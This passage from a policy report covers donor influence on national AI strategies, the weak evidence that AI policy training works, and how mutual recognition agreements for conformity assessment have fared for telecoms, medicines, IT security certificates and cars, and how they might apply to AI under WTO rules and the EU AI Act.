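Other donors combine aid with business more loosely. According to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global*, Italy's Ministry of Enterprises and Made in Italy leads the AI Hub for Sustainable Development with UNDP. The hub has arranged seven partnerships between African developers and European companies. These partnerships may bring the developers customers and computing power they could not get at home, but the ministry also has its own reasons to want them because it is responsible for Italian industry.

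A donor's rules can enter a country's law even if the donor doesn't formally make them a condition of aid. For example, the donor pays for advice on a national AI strategy, and the strategy adopts certain principles. Officials trained by the donor then draft a bill based on those principles. If the bill refers to technical standards, they are likely to be ones that the advisers know and the donor's companies already meet.

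Germany was open about this aim. Its development agency, GIZ, ran the FAIR Forward programme in seven African and Asian countries from 2019 to 2026. According to *FAIR Forward Impact Report and Replication Kit* (Dubey, Salvi and colleagues, 2026), one of the programme's goals was to introduce a framework "built on European and international premises" into the policy debate in three countries. These premises included transparency, data protection and the ability to trace how a decision was made. The programme also supported national strategies in Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda.

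Those principles protect citizens, and the governments were free to reject them. Problems arise later if a country copies European law without the institutions it depends on. Even the EU had to postpone its high-risk rules, partly because member states were slow to set up their authorities. An African country that adopted the same rules could find that nobody there was able to check compliance.

The United States has a similar ambition, though it objects to global governance. Trump's order on AI exports is meant to get other countries to adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology. As for China, the US organisation Freedom House noted in 2018 that Uganda and Tanzania had passed restrictive media and cybercrime laws after Chinese officials and companies became more active there. The timing alone does not prove Chinese influence, as both governments had their own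 reasons to control critics.

Donors can defend conditions on their funding on several grounds. They have to explain to taxpayers what the money achieved, and a condition can protect people where the law does not, for example by requiring a hospital to test software on local patients before relying on it. Similar rules across countries also make trade easier. American and Chinese officials also fear that if they do not supply a country's AI systems, their rival will.

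Recipients mostly want more choice and a larger share of the benefits. In the speeches that Jahangir and Hendrix collected, Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, supported a fund for AI capacity and pointed out that AI infrastructure depends on minerals such as cobalt, of which her country is the largest producer. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted more of Africa's minerals processed and more technology developed on the continent. These countries already contribute to the industry, so they can reasonably claim to be treated as partners.

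Competition among donors gives recipients some bargaining power, because a government with many offers can turn down a bad condition. Kenya, for example, has a lab and a policy hub from the British-Canadian programme, received German help with its strategy and hosted the launch of AI 10 Billion. It also belongs to the International Network of AI safety institutes and WAICO. Lesotho has fewer offers and fewer officials to read the contracts, so it would gain more from independent legal and technical advice than from another competing supplier.

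### Whether training works

The United Nations claimed that over 87 per cent of graduates of GIZ's course for policymakers had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. It gave no source, and the course's history makes the figure very hard to believe.

*Handbook for Implementing a Capacity Building Programme for Policy Makers on AI* (Adams, Aneja and colleagues, 2022) describes the first course, which ran online in late 2021. Most participants were mid-level or senior officials from Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa, Uganda and the Indian state of Telangana. Eighteen months later, in mid-2023, Rwanda had just approved a national AI policy. But according to the FCDO review, researchers were still helping to draft the strategies of Ghana, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa in the year to April 2025, and Telangana is not a country. The claim could be true of this group only if nearly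 all the graduates came from Rwanda.

Later courses do not show that the training leads to national AI strategies either. GIZ's *Handbook for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Training for Policymakers* (2024) covers a version held in Indonesia from November 2023 to March 2024, but Indonesia had already published its national AI strategy in 2020. The participants finished by designing trial policies and getting feedback from experts, which is a sensible way to teach but falls well short of putting a national strategy into operation.

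Dubey and colleagues, reporting on the whole German programme, use a more modest measure. The benchmark was for 52 of 70 decision-makers (74 per cent) to confirm that policies in their country reflected concerns such as data protection and ethical standards. The UN's figure may have started as a similar survey answer that someone later overstated. Even this measure relies on the opinions of people close to the work, and GIZ states that nobody independently verified the report's data.

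Some of the programme's other figures count people who might benefit. It is supposed to have improved AI governance for more than 165 million people, more than the combined population of Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda. That number seems to include everyone in each country that received policy help, whether or not any AI system treats them differently as a result. The 250,000 downloads of the programme's language datasets are better evidence, because each one shows that somebody wanted the data.

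Training can change what governments do, as researchers have found in other fields. In an experiment published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. The invitation and session made a mayor's town about 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters. That is a good result for a short meeting, but the policy was cheap and a mayor could introduce it alone. A course on national AI strategy is unlikely to have an effect several times larger.

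There is still little outside evaluation of AI capacity-building. In 2024 IDRC, a funder of AI for Development, hired an outside consultancy, Genesis Analytics, to evaluate the programme's first phase. The main lessons in the FCDO review are that the programme should connect its labs better with companies and governments, share knowledge more widely and communicate its impact more clearly. IDRC chose and paid the consultants, and evaluations that managers commission themselves tend to be more favourable than those from an independent office.

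The second phase's policy work will be judged by how many countries improve their score on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which IDRC helped to fund. The ministry expected to report the first results in its 2026/27 review. A country's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the programme, so any improvement would need to be compared with the change in similar countries that received no help.

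GIZ's *Lessons Learned of FAIR Forward* (2026) advises organisers of hackathons, short events at which programmers build trial products, to follow up the results and help establish local data infrastructure and governance. The same probably applies to a regulator's two-day course.

Better evidence may come from the £2.75 million AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, which the UK government has announced with IDRC and the philanthropic funder Community Jameel. Britain is contributing £1 million, according to iAfrica. IDinsight and J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials, will do the work. IDRC has a separate project to evaluate uses of AI in poorer countries.

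Both efforts concentrate on whether AI applications help people, not on whether training makes anyone better at regulating those applications. Funders could test the training quite cheaply by offering places on a course by lottery. After the course, they could give everyone who applied the same supplier's file, with known faults in it, and compare how many faults the people with and without places found.

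## How a mutual recognition agreement works and where AI law allows one

A country that cannot train enough inspectors can use the findings of inspectors elsewhere, and a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) legally requires both sides to accept each other's findings. The agreement is meant to end duplicate testing. The European Commission's *EU launches tool to help exporters seize benefits of Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2023) explains that exporters usually must get their goods certified in the destination country even if they already hold a certificate at home.

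Under most mutual recognition agreements, each country keeps its own rules and agrees only that the other's laboratories and certifiers are competent to check products against those rules.

### From first draft to suspension

The European Community and United States' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) illustrates every stage of the process. Negotiators first choose which products to include. This agreement has a general framework and six annexes, and only products covered by an annex benefit. The annexes cover telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices.

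They then compare requirements. Each annex refers to both sides' laws, so a laboratory knows what it must test for the other market. The two sets of rules don't have to be equally strict, and the agreement expressly does not require either side to accept the other's standards, so a German laboratory testing a radio for sale in Chicago applies American rules.

Next, each government designates the laboratories and certifiers that it considers competent. For telecommunications, the designating authorities were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Federal Communications Commission in the United States, and the economics ministry in Germany. Each had to apply the importing side's criteria, which drew on international guides for laboratories and certifiers. Accreditation helps because the partner does not have to rely on the other government's judgement alone.

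A designated body can start work for the other market only once it is on an agreed list. The importing side has 60 days to accept or oppose the body, and can take another 30 days to examine evidence that it is not competent. If the importing side contests the body with documented evidence, the body stays off the list but can try again after an inspection.

Even then, recognition does not start at once. The telecommunications annex set a 24-month trial period for building confidence. Regulators had to accept and evaluate test reports from the other side's bodies, then issue any approval within six weeks. They could watch how well each body performed before giving up their own checks. The trial could not end until enough bodies had been accepted under the electrical safety annex, so a dispute over electrical goods could delay recognition for telephones.

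A joint committee runs the agreement. Each side has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so neither can force the other to list a laboratory. Suspending one is much easier. A government that doubts a listed body must explain its objection in writing, and the body can reply. If the specialist committee for that sector does not settle the matter within 10 days, it goes to the joint committee. If that committee does not decide within another 10 days, the body is suspended at the objecting side's request. Its earlier certificates normally remain valid unless a regulator rejects them on grounds such as safety.

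Each government also keeps the right to set its own level of protection and to take any dangerous product off the market immediately, giving its reasons within 15 days. It must announce most changes to its relevant laws 60 days before they take effect, and it can leave the agreement with six months' notice.

The same procedure could work for AI, but it would be slow. A frontier developer may release several models during a 24-month trial, and the bodies under observation would need to learn new tests in that time. The suspension rules would suit AI better. A government that discovered a laboratory had missed a dangerous capability could stop relying on that laboratory within about three weeks, without waiting for its partner to agree.

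### Test results, certificates and whole rules

States can recognise more or less of each other's work. The table shows how much judgement the importing state gives up in each case.

| What the state accepts | Whose rules the checker applies | What the importing state still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | The importing state's | Whether the results justify approval | The telecommunications annex during its trial period |
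| Certificates | The importing state's | Whether to act if a product later proves unsafe | The same annex after the trial |
| Whole rules | The exporting state's | Whether it can justify an exception | The EU's internal market |

Suppose Lesotho had a working regulator and an agreement with Botswana on software that reads chest X-rays. If Lesotho recognised test results, it would accept a Botswanan laboratory's measurement of how many tuberculosis cases the software missed, then judge for itself whether the number was low enough. If Lesotho recognised certificates, the laboratory would also decide whether the software met Lesotho's limit. If Lesotho recognised Botswana's rules, it would admit any software that was legal in Botswana, even if Botswana allowed more missed cases.

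Recognition of whole rules is very rare. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), a study for the OECD, found only two examples, one in the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. Both are part of much wider economic integration, and the EU also has the Commission to enforce its rules and a court to settle disputes.

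In an intermediate form, which the EU calls an enhanced MRA, the partner country first brings its rules into line with the EU's, and the two sides then recognise each other's assessments. The European Commission offers these agreements to neighbouring countries. They save companies more than an ordinary MRA does, because a manufacturer can design one product for both markets. However, the partner has to copy rules that it had little say in writing.

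Correia de Brito and colleagues counted more than 130 MRAs, most commonly for telecommunications equipment, electronics and the manufacture of medicines. They found positive effects on trade, though the evidence was not always strong. One likely reason is that most of the cost of selling in several countries comes from differences between their rules, which an ordinary MRA does not change. An AI company that must build a separate version of its system for each market will save little by testing every version in one laboratory.

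### What WTO rules require

Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) already have some duties to consider recognition. The agreement is meant to keep product rules from restricting trade more than necessary.

Article 2.7 concerns whole rules. Members must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's regulations as equivalent if they are satisfied that those regulations achieve the same objectives as their own. A government must therefore consider a request seriously but may refuse it.

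Article 6, on assessments, is somewhat stronger. Members must accept the results of foreign conformity assessment "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ from theirs, as long as they are satisfied that those procedures give equivalent assurance. They may first consult the other government about whether its assessment bodies are competent and likely to remain so. They must take accreditation into account as a sign of competence, and they may limit acceptance to bodies that the exporting government has designated. The article only encourages members to negotiate MRAs.

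Both articles leave the main judgement to the importing state. A government challenging a refusal would have to show that its partner had no good reason to be unsatisfied. That would be difficult in a dispute over AI, because experts have not agreed on how to measure robustness or bias.

When a manufacturer changes a product that has already passed, Article 5.2.7 of the agreement limits the new assessment to what is needed to show that the product still complies. This could spare an X-ray program a full review after every minor update. It helps much less with a retrained model, whose behaviour may have changed in ways that only a full set of tests would find. Article 10.7 encourages countries that have an agreement to let others join it or to negotiate similar ones. Under Article 11, members must advise others that ask for help with meeting foreign requirements or setting up assessment bodies,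 and give priority to the least developed countries. Lesotho could use this to ask for technical assistance, although the agreement doesn't require anyone to spend a specific amount.

The TBT Agreement covers products but excludes services, and AI can be either. An X-ray machine with built-in AI is clearly a product. A chatbot used through a website looks more like a service, and downloaded software is somewhere in between. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, treats the classification of generative AI as unresolved and argues that the classification determines which WTO rules apply.

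The EU has treated its AI Act as relevant to trade in products. Slides by Locks (2023) list the Act among the measures that governments have notified to the WTO's TBT Committee, where other members can comment on them. Notification does not settle whether the WTO's product rules cover AI, since a government may notify a law simply to be safe. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) argues that the WTO should find out what those rules can do for AI before writing new ones, though she lists whether AI fits them among the main difficulties.

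If a frontier model is a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies instead. It lets a member recognise the licences or certificates of foreign service suppliers, but a member that does so must give other countries a fair chance to negotiate the same treatment. The GATS has no equivalent of the duty to accept foreign test results whenever possible. The legal scholar Soprana also found it uncertain how far the GATS covers AI, because governments negotiated it in the early 1990s. The WTO's recognition duties are therefore clearer and stronger for AI inside physical goods than for the general-purpose models that worry safety institutes most.

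The TBT Agreement also does not cover the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, so a health ministry can set conditions for the software it buys without considering whether a foreign rule is equivalent.

### Article 39 of the EU AI Act

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act provides for mutual recognition. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, which gives the current text, an assessment body from outside the EU may do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with the body's home country and the body either meets the requirements for notified bodies in Article 31 or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Article 31 covers matters such as independence, technical staff and confidentiality.

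This is the traditional kind of recognition. A laboratory in Tokyo could certify a system for sale in Europe, but it would apply the AI Act, not Japanese law. Nothing in Article 39 lets the EU accept a foreign AI law as equivalent.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 127* page, this part of the Act's preamble states that the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments for recognising assessments and, in particular, pursue MRAs with other countries. The recital links this to the EU's commitments under the TBT Agreement. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties of their own, so nobody could force the Commission to open negotiations.

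Article 39 covers only the work of notified bodies. A provider that may assess its own system therefore needs no MRA, wherever it is based. Notified bodies also have no role in checking general-purpose models, so an agreement under Article 39 would not require the EU to accept a British or Japanese evaluation of a frontier model.

Article 39 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 39*, but the high-risk duties that notified bodies would check do not begin until December 2027. The EU could use the time in between to run a trial period like the one the American agreement required, but it would first need partners and finished standards.

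### Whether any agreement covers AI

The EU does not appear to have concluded an agreement under Article 39 or opened talks on one, though officials could discuss the subject in existing joint committees without announcing it. The obvious candidates are the seven countries with which the European Commission listed MRAs in 2023: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Under the US agreement, for example, the two sides can add an annex by exchanging letters, and it takes effect 30 days after both confirm that they have completed their own procedures. Building confidence would take longer than these formal steps.

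Switzerland has the most to lose from a delay. The Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) describes an agreement that covers 20 product sectors and allows products on the Swiss market to be sold in the EU without further administrative procedures. But Switzerland Global Enterprise, the country's export promotion agency, warns that the agreement does not automatically extend to new requirements under the AI Act. It lists medical devices with AI-assisted diagnosis among the affected products. A Zurich company's certificate could therefore cover the medical device requirements for its X-ray reader but not the AI requirements.

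Swiss manufacturers faced new requirements in 2021, when the EU's new rules on medical devices took effect before the two sides had updated the MRA to match. GMP Compliance's *EU-Switzerland* reported that new Swiss devices of medium or high risk would need certificates from bodies inside the EU. Switzerland sent 46 per cent of its medical device exports to the EU but supplied only 10 per cent of the EU's device imports, so the EU was under much less pressure to settle. The two sides signed an updated MRA on 2 March 2026 as part of a wider package, but MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) noted that it would not enter into force until the rest of the package did.

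Trade agreements that mention AI mostly promise cooperation. Da Fonseca Azevedo found five by October 2024, four involving Singapore and one between Britain and New Zealand. The agreement between Britain and Singapore goes furthest, with provisions on technical standards, transparent algorithms and opportunities for joint testing. Joint testing could help each government judge whether the other's tests are any good, but it does not oblige either to accept the results.

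The EU signed a digital trade agreement with Singapore in May 2025 and finished negotiating one with South Korea in March 2025. Neither creates a system for recognising AI assessments. Both deal mainly with matters such as data flows, electronic contracts and access to source code.

EU officials want a broader agreement on AI security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a Politico report that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had promised to keep seeking one despite American resistance. She also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Such an agreement would cover common rules and monitoring, and the EU could conclude it without accepting any foreign certificates.

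One reason for the lack of agreements is that few countries have anything to exchange. ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation* points out that MRAs help when the destination country's law requires an outside assessment. The EU will require one for some AI systems, but the US federal government, Britain and Japan have no similar general requirement. Companies from those three countries would gain from an agreement under Article 39, but European companies would gain little in return unless the deal also covered other goods.

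Many governments may also have few competent testing bodies to nominate. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that most were better prepared institutionally than for technical evaluation, verification and compliance. It recommended coordinating evaluations to produce evidence that others could compare and review. A partner would need such evidence before listing a foreign testing body.

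### How the number of agreements grows

A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) between two countries does not extend to a third. Under Article 19 of the agreement between the European Community and the United States, neither side has to accept results from a country that has an MRA only with the other. If the United States recognises Japanese laboratories and the EU recognises American ones, the EU still does not have to recognise Japanese ones.

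As an illustration, suppose that ten states wanted to recognise one another's AI assessments through bilateral agreements. Each would need nine partners, and each agreement would serve two states, so the total is:

n(n − 1) ÷ 2 = 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

The International Network of AI safety institutes has ten members, so it would need 45 agreements to cover every pair. If each agreement had six annexes, like the American one, officials would have to negotiate and maintain 270 annexes. The 38 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would need 703 agreements.

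Because of Brexit, the EU's agreement with Switzerland stopped covering trade between Switzerland and Britain. According to SECO's *Recognition in relation to conformity assessment*, the two countries have since concluded two mutual recognition agreements of their own, which cover eight of the sectors in the Swiss agreement with the EU.

A single agreement among all ten states would avoid the need for many separate ones, but each state would have to trust nine others at once. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) takes a more gradual approach for telecommunications equipment. Its members share one voluntary arrangement, under which they can start by accepting each other's test reports and move on to certificates when they are ready.

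### The accreditation route

Accreditation bodies have built a network that does not depend on treaties between governments. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered accreditation of laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered accreditation of certifiers. Under their arrangements, accreditation bodies evaluate one another and accept each other's accreditations as equivalent. A new member joins one network instead of signing an agreement with every existing member.

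For AI, the route begins with the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. To be certified, a company must have an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, assign responsibilities, and check and improve its own procedures. A certifier audits whether the company does this. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra requirements for the certifier, including what its auditors must know about AI. A national accreditation body checks the certifier, and the international arrangements give other countries a reason to trust that check.

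These arrangements do not bind governments, as Correia de Brito and colleagues stress, but a state can give them legal effect by referring to them in a treaty. The conformity assessment annex of the trade agreement between Australia and the EU, published by the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT), makes accreditation by a member of the ILAC or IAF arrangements "or their successors" one condition for accepting European results. The reference to successors covers the two organisations' plan to merge. Australia may still require its own final approval for electrical products. Once the two governments had decided that the network's judgement was good enough, they did not have to examine every laboratory themselves.

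A similar clause for AI would be easy to write, but a partner would learn little about a model's safety from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard sets no pass mark for refusing dangerous requests or reading X-rays accurately. The certificate may cover only part of a company, and a model can change between audits while the procedures stay the same.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, yet it is one of the two developers in the EU's investigation into hacking by AI agents. This does not mean that the auditors made a mistake, because a company can have sound procedures for managing risk and still release or test an agent that behaves unexpectedly.

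For AI systems themselves, Kuch and Kirmes propose product certification. An assessor would check each component with a suitable method, such as inspecting the data and testing the model in a laboratory, and then certify the whole system. Because there are no agreed tests yet, they also suggest creating shared reference datasets, which might be synthetic. Laboratories in two countries could then run the same test on the same data and compare the results.

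### Why a mapping is not recognition

Governments have also compared their voluntary frameworks for AI. AI Verify, which Singapore launched in 2022, combines questions about a company's procedures with software that tests a model for qualities such as fairness and robustness. The American AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, groups its advice under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In October 2023 the two governments published a "crosswalk" that matches the parts of one framework to related parts of the other.

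A company that has worked through AI Verify can use the mapping to see which American recommendations it has probably met and which still need attention. The mapping saves time and helps officials see where the frameworks differ. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap and consistency between rules, and includes mapping tools among the ways to achieve it.

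A mapping shows that two documents cover the same subject, but not that they are equally strict. Both frameworks may require a company to measure bias, for example, but with different tests or limits. A company therefore cannot rely on the mapping alone to show that meeting one framework's requirements also meets the other's.

The mapping also lists no competent laboratories and gives nobody a right to sell anything. Because both frameworks are voluntary, neither government requires a check that it could waive for the other's companies. The mapping could still be a useful start if both countries later made such checks compulsory, because officials would already have done part of the comparison that an MRA needs.

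### An illustration of when recognition pays

Even a well-designed agreement may not be worth having. Imagine a state that expects one unsafe AI system among the applications it receives each year. The state's own inspectors would pass that system with probability q_d, and foreign inspectors would pass it with probability q_f. If it reached the market, it would cause a loss of L. Accepting the foreign checks in place of its own would save the state and its companies S a year. The state gains when the saving is larger than the extra expected loss:

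S > (q_f − q_d)L

Suppose that the saving is $2 million, domestic inspectors miss 5 per cent of unsafe systems and foreign inspectors miss 6 per cent. The difference is one percentage point, so recognition stops paying when L exceeds $200 million:

$2 million ÷ 0.01 = $200 million

A faulty program for sorting job applications might cause less harm than that, so the state should probably accept the foreign check. A frontier model that could help someone attack a power grid might cause far more. If the loss were $100 billion, recognition would be worthwhile only if the foreign inspectors' miss rate were no more than 0.002 percentage points above the domestic rate. No existing evaluation can measure such a small difference, so the state could not know whether to accept the foreign check.

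If foreign inspectors are at least as good as domestic ones, recognition is worthwhile however large the loss from missing an unsafe system. This favours recognition by small states. A country with no inspectors of its own misses every unsafe system, so almost any competent foreign check is an improvement, although the country may still need to adjust the product to local conditions.

The formula is too favourable to recognition when an imported system has already passed a check in its home country, as is often the case, because the importing state is then choosing between two checks and one. If foreign inspectors miss 6 per cent of unsafe systems and domestic inspectors independently miss 5 per cent, both together miss only 0.3 per cent. Dropping the domestic check raises that figure by 5.7 percentage points, so recognition stops being worthwhile at a loss of about $35 million instead of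 $200 million. The second check adds much less protection if both laboratories run the same tests, because they will tend to miss the same faults.

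## What mutual recognition has achieved for cars, medicines and secure IT products

Governments have recognised each other's safety checks for decades, with mixed results even between close trading partners. The EU and the United States, for example, took 21 years to get from a signed promise on medicine factories to full recognition of each other's inspectors.

### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The European Community and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998, after four years of negotiations. Chief executives from both sides had campaigned hard for it. They wanted a single test that every country would accept, and some estimates of the savings exceeded $1.5 billion. In 2016, Correia de Brito and colleagues found that only two of the agreement's six sectoral annexes were working, and that these covered about a fifth of the trade the agreement was meant to help.

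| Annex | Trial period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | 24 months | Began working in December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | 24 months | Began working in December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | Worked from June 2000 until 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never worked; the EU suspended it in 2003 |
| Medical devices | 3 years, then 2 more | Lapsed in 2003 without ever working |
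| Manufacture of medicines | 3 years | Failed at first; began working in November 2017 |

Telecommunications was one of the easier sectors because the market was already global and manufacturers increasingly followed international standards. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 laboratories and certifiers for telecommunications and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. But the EU had already relaxed its telecommunications rules in 1998 to let manufacturers declare that their own products complied, and it did the same for electromagnetic compatibility in 2004. American exporters then no longer needed a certificate for Europe, so the half of the agreement that let American bodies issue those certificates no longer served a purpose.

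The boats annex had a similar weakness. Only the EU required outside certification, and American boatbuilders already had European certifiers they trusted. When the EU added limits on noise and emissions to its safety rules, the annex no longer matched the law and fell out of use.

The electrical safety annex failed because of a dispute over who could inspect laboratories. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which laboratories may certify electrical equipment for workplaces. The annex required OSHA to rely on European authorities to visit European laboratories, but OSHA insisted on making its own visits and began charging for them in October 2000. OSHA had some reason for caution, since applications came from 15 countries and many were incomplete or in languages other than English. Correia de Brito and colleagues argue that a cooperative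 committee could have solved these problems.

The EU suspended its obligations under the electrical safety annex in January 2003. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003), ministers complained that the United States had failed to keep a legal authority capable of carrying out the annex. The EU had little bargaining power because it already let American manufacturers declare their own electrical goods safe. It later asked OSHA to accept similar declarations from European companies. OSHA refused in December 2010 and kept its requirement for independent testing, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU’s electrical safety system*.

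The European and US systems differed on which medical devices needed checking. European manufacturers could declare their own low-risk devices compliant, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to keep control of such products. Negotiators left high-risk devices out of the annex and used 21 pages to list the types it covered. The FDA was still unwilling to give up its own checks.

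Consumer groups welcomed its resistance. TACD, a coalition of American and European consumer organisations, objected in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) that the devices annex would hand a public regulator's duties to private bodies abroad. It also argued that recognition could tie two countries' rules together and make later improvements harder. The boats annex suggests the opposite risk, since the EU tightened its rules anyway and recognition ended. But the breast implant scandal later showed that the coalition was right to worry about private certifiers.

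By 2004 the European Commission had concluded that agreements of this kind with the United States were not worth extending. It preferred sectors in which both sides already followed similar rules. That year the two sides signed a separate agreement covering 49 types of marine equipment. Both had based their requirements on those of the International Maritime Organization, where officials from many more countries had already done the hard work of agreeing on the rules. Each side could therefore accept, without more testing, products that met the other's requirements.

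### Twenty-one years to recognise medicine inspectors

The medicines annex covers factory inspections. Inspectors check that a manufacturer keeps its equipment clean, tests its ingredients and records what it does. Regulators call this good manufacturing practice. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

The 1998 text gave the FDA three years to decide whether European inspection systems were equivalent to its own. The FDA wanted to examine each country's laws and practices and to have European officials join its staff for training and inspections, but it said it lacked the money. Canada managed to assess the same 15 countries within its own, shorter trial period, so the task was possible. The FDA had less interest in succeeding, and one of its officials said it would not compromise its health mission for the sake of the trade balance.

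In 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to recognise foreign inspections that met American requirements, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the US congressional watchdog, GAO. The FDA also needed help, because a growing share of the factories supplying the United States were abroad. In a 2017 speech, Corrigan (2017), then a senior FDA official, said that China had almost three to four times as many inspections with the worst result as the EU and the United States. If the FDA relied on German inspections, for example, it could send its own inspectors to riskier places.

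Regulators then worked together for nearly three years before signing an amended annex in 2017. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), the EU accepted the FDA in June 2017, and the FDA accepted European inspectorates in batches, beginning that November with countries including France, Italy and Sweden. Germany's followed in June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last, on 11 July 2019. From that day, importers in the EU no longer had to retest medicines made and tested in the United States. The FDA did not finish assessing the EU's authorities for veterinary medicines until 29 May 2026.

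The FDA could also accept part of an inspectorate's work. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the agency's finding for human medicines in Malta excludes sterile products, and its finding for Slovakia covers only certain active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. The arrangement still excludes human vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma, and both sides keep the right to inspect any factory themselves.

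Regulators now use the arrangement routinely. In the year to September 2025, the FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counted 368 recognised inspections in the EU and 24 in Britain. The FDA itself made 199 routine inspections in the EU, but that number includes inspections of medical device factories, which the agreement does not cover.

There is less evidence that the saved time went to riskier factories. GAO found that the FDA made 36 per cent fewer drug inspections in 2023 than in 2019, partly because it had lost many investigators. Recognition may have eased that shortage, but it did not lead to a large increase in visits to Asia. In 2020 the FDA began using European inspections of factories in countries such as China and India, but its 2025 report counts none in either country. Since October 2025, European authorities have been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections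 outside the United States.

### Certificates for secure IT products

Governments buy firewalls, smart cards and operating systems that they cannot easily examine themselves. The Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408), gives governments a shared way to evaluate them. A developer states what its product protects and how. A laboratory then tests those claims, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

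Canada, France, Germany, Britain and the United States agreed in 1998 to accept one another's security certificates for IT products. Their agreement, known as the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, has since grown to about 30 countries. Roughly half can issue certificates that the rest accept, including the United States, Germany, Japan, India and Singapore. The others only accept certificates. Britain joined them in 2019, when it stopped issuing its own.

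This division suits countries that need secure products but cannot support their own laboratories. A country that wants to issue certificates must let experts from other members watch it at work, and established issuers are checked again at least every five years. All members can then accept one laboratory's approval without negotiating dozens of separate bilateral agreements.

The arrangement also shows that recognition can shrink. Each certificate carries one of seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level does not necessarily mean a more secure product, because a laboratory can examine a modest claim very closely. Members originally accepted certificates up to level 4. But laboratories applied the general method differently, so two certificates at the same level could rest on quite different tests. Level 4 evaluations were also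 slow and expensive.

In 2014 the members lowered the general limit to level 2. They still accept deeper examinations, up to level 4, if the laboratory used a collaborative protection profile, which sets out security requirements and tests for one type of product, such as network devices. Experts from governments, laboratories and companies write these profiles together. Existing certificates and evaluations already under way had a three-year transition period.

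A smaller European group accepted much higher levels for smart cards and similar hardware because its members had worked closely together on how to attack and test these products. An EU certification scheme began replacing that arrangement in 2025.

The arrangement is not legally binding, and a government may refuse to accept a certificate for a product it wants to use to protect classified information. This national security exemption probably helped the arrangement survive, since few intelligence agencies would let a foreign laboratory decide which products are safe for state secrets. It also makes certificates least useful to governments for the products whose failure would be most serious.

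Even the stricter European checks missed a serious fault. In 2017 researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, showed that a code library in Infineon's security chips produced encryption keys so weak that an attacker could work out the secret key from the public one. The chips had high-level certificates from Germany, and the flaw had gone unnoticed for about five years. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on around 760,000 identity cards. Mutual recognition spreads such mistakes to more countries, because those that accept a laboratory's work also accept the flaws it missed.

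### Cars and the new rules for automated driving

Car approvals are the oldest of these schemes. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries write common regulations for features such as brakes, lights and seat belts. A manufacturer takes a new type of vehicle or part to the approval authority of any participating country. If it passes, other countries that apply the same regulation must accept the approval without retesting. The approving country must also check that the factory's products continue to match the approved type.

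The agreement combines harmonisation with mutual recognition, so one design and one set of tests can serve many markets. Members can choose which regulations to apply, so a country can join before it is ready to accept all of them. The EU, Japan, Britain, Australia and South Korea take part.

The United States never joined. Since 1966, US law has required manufacturers to certify their own vehicles, and the federal road safety agency buys some of them to test and can order recalls. American officials therefore issue no approvals that Europe could accept in exchange for its own. In August 2025 the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards, but their joint statement created no procedure for doing so.

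The 1958 system already covers some automated driving. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, lets a car steer and brake by itself on motorways while the driver remains ready to take over. Germany approved a Mercedes-Benz system under it in December 2021. Other countries that apply the regulation must accept that approval for the vehicle, although their traffic laws still determine whether a driver may look away from the road.

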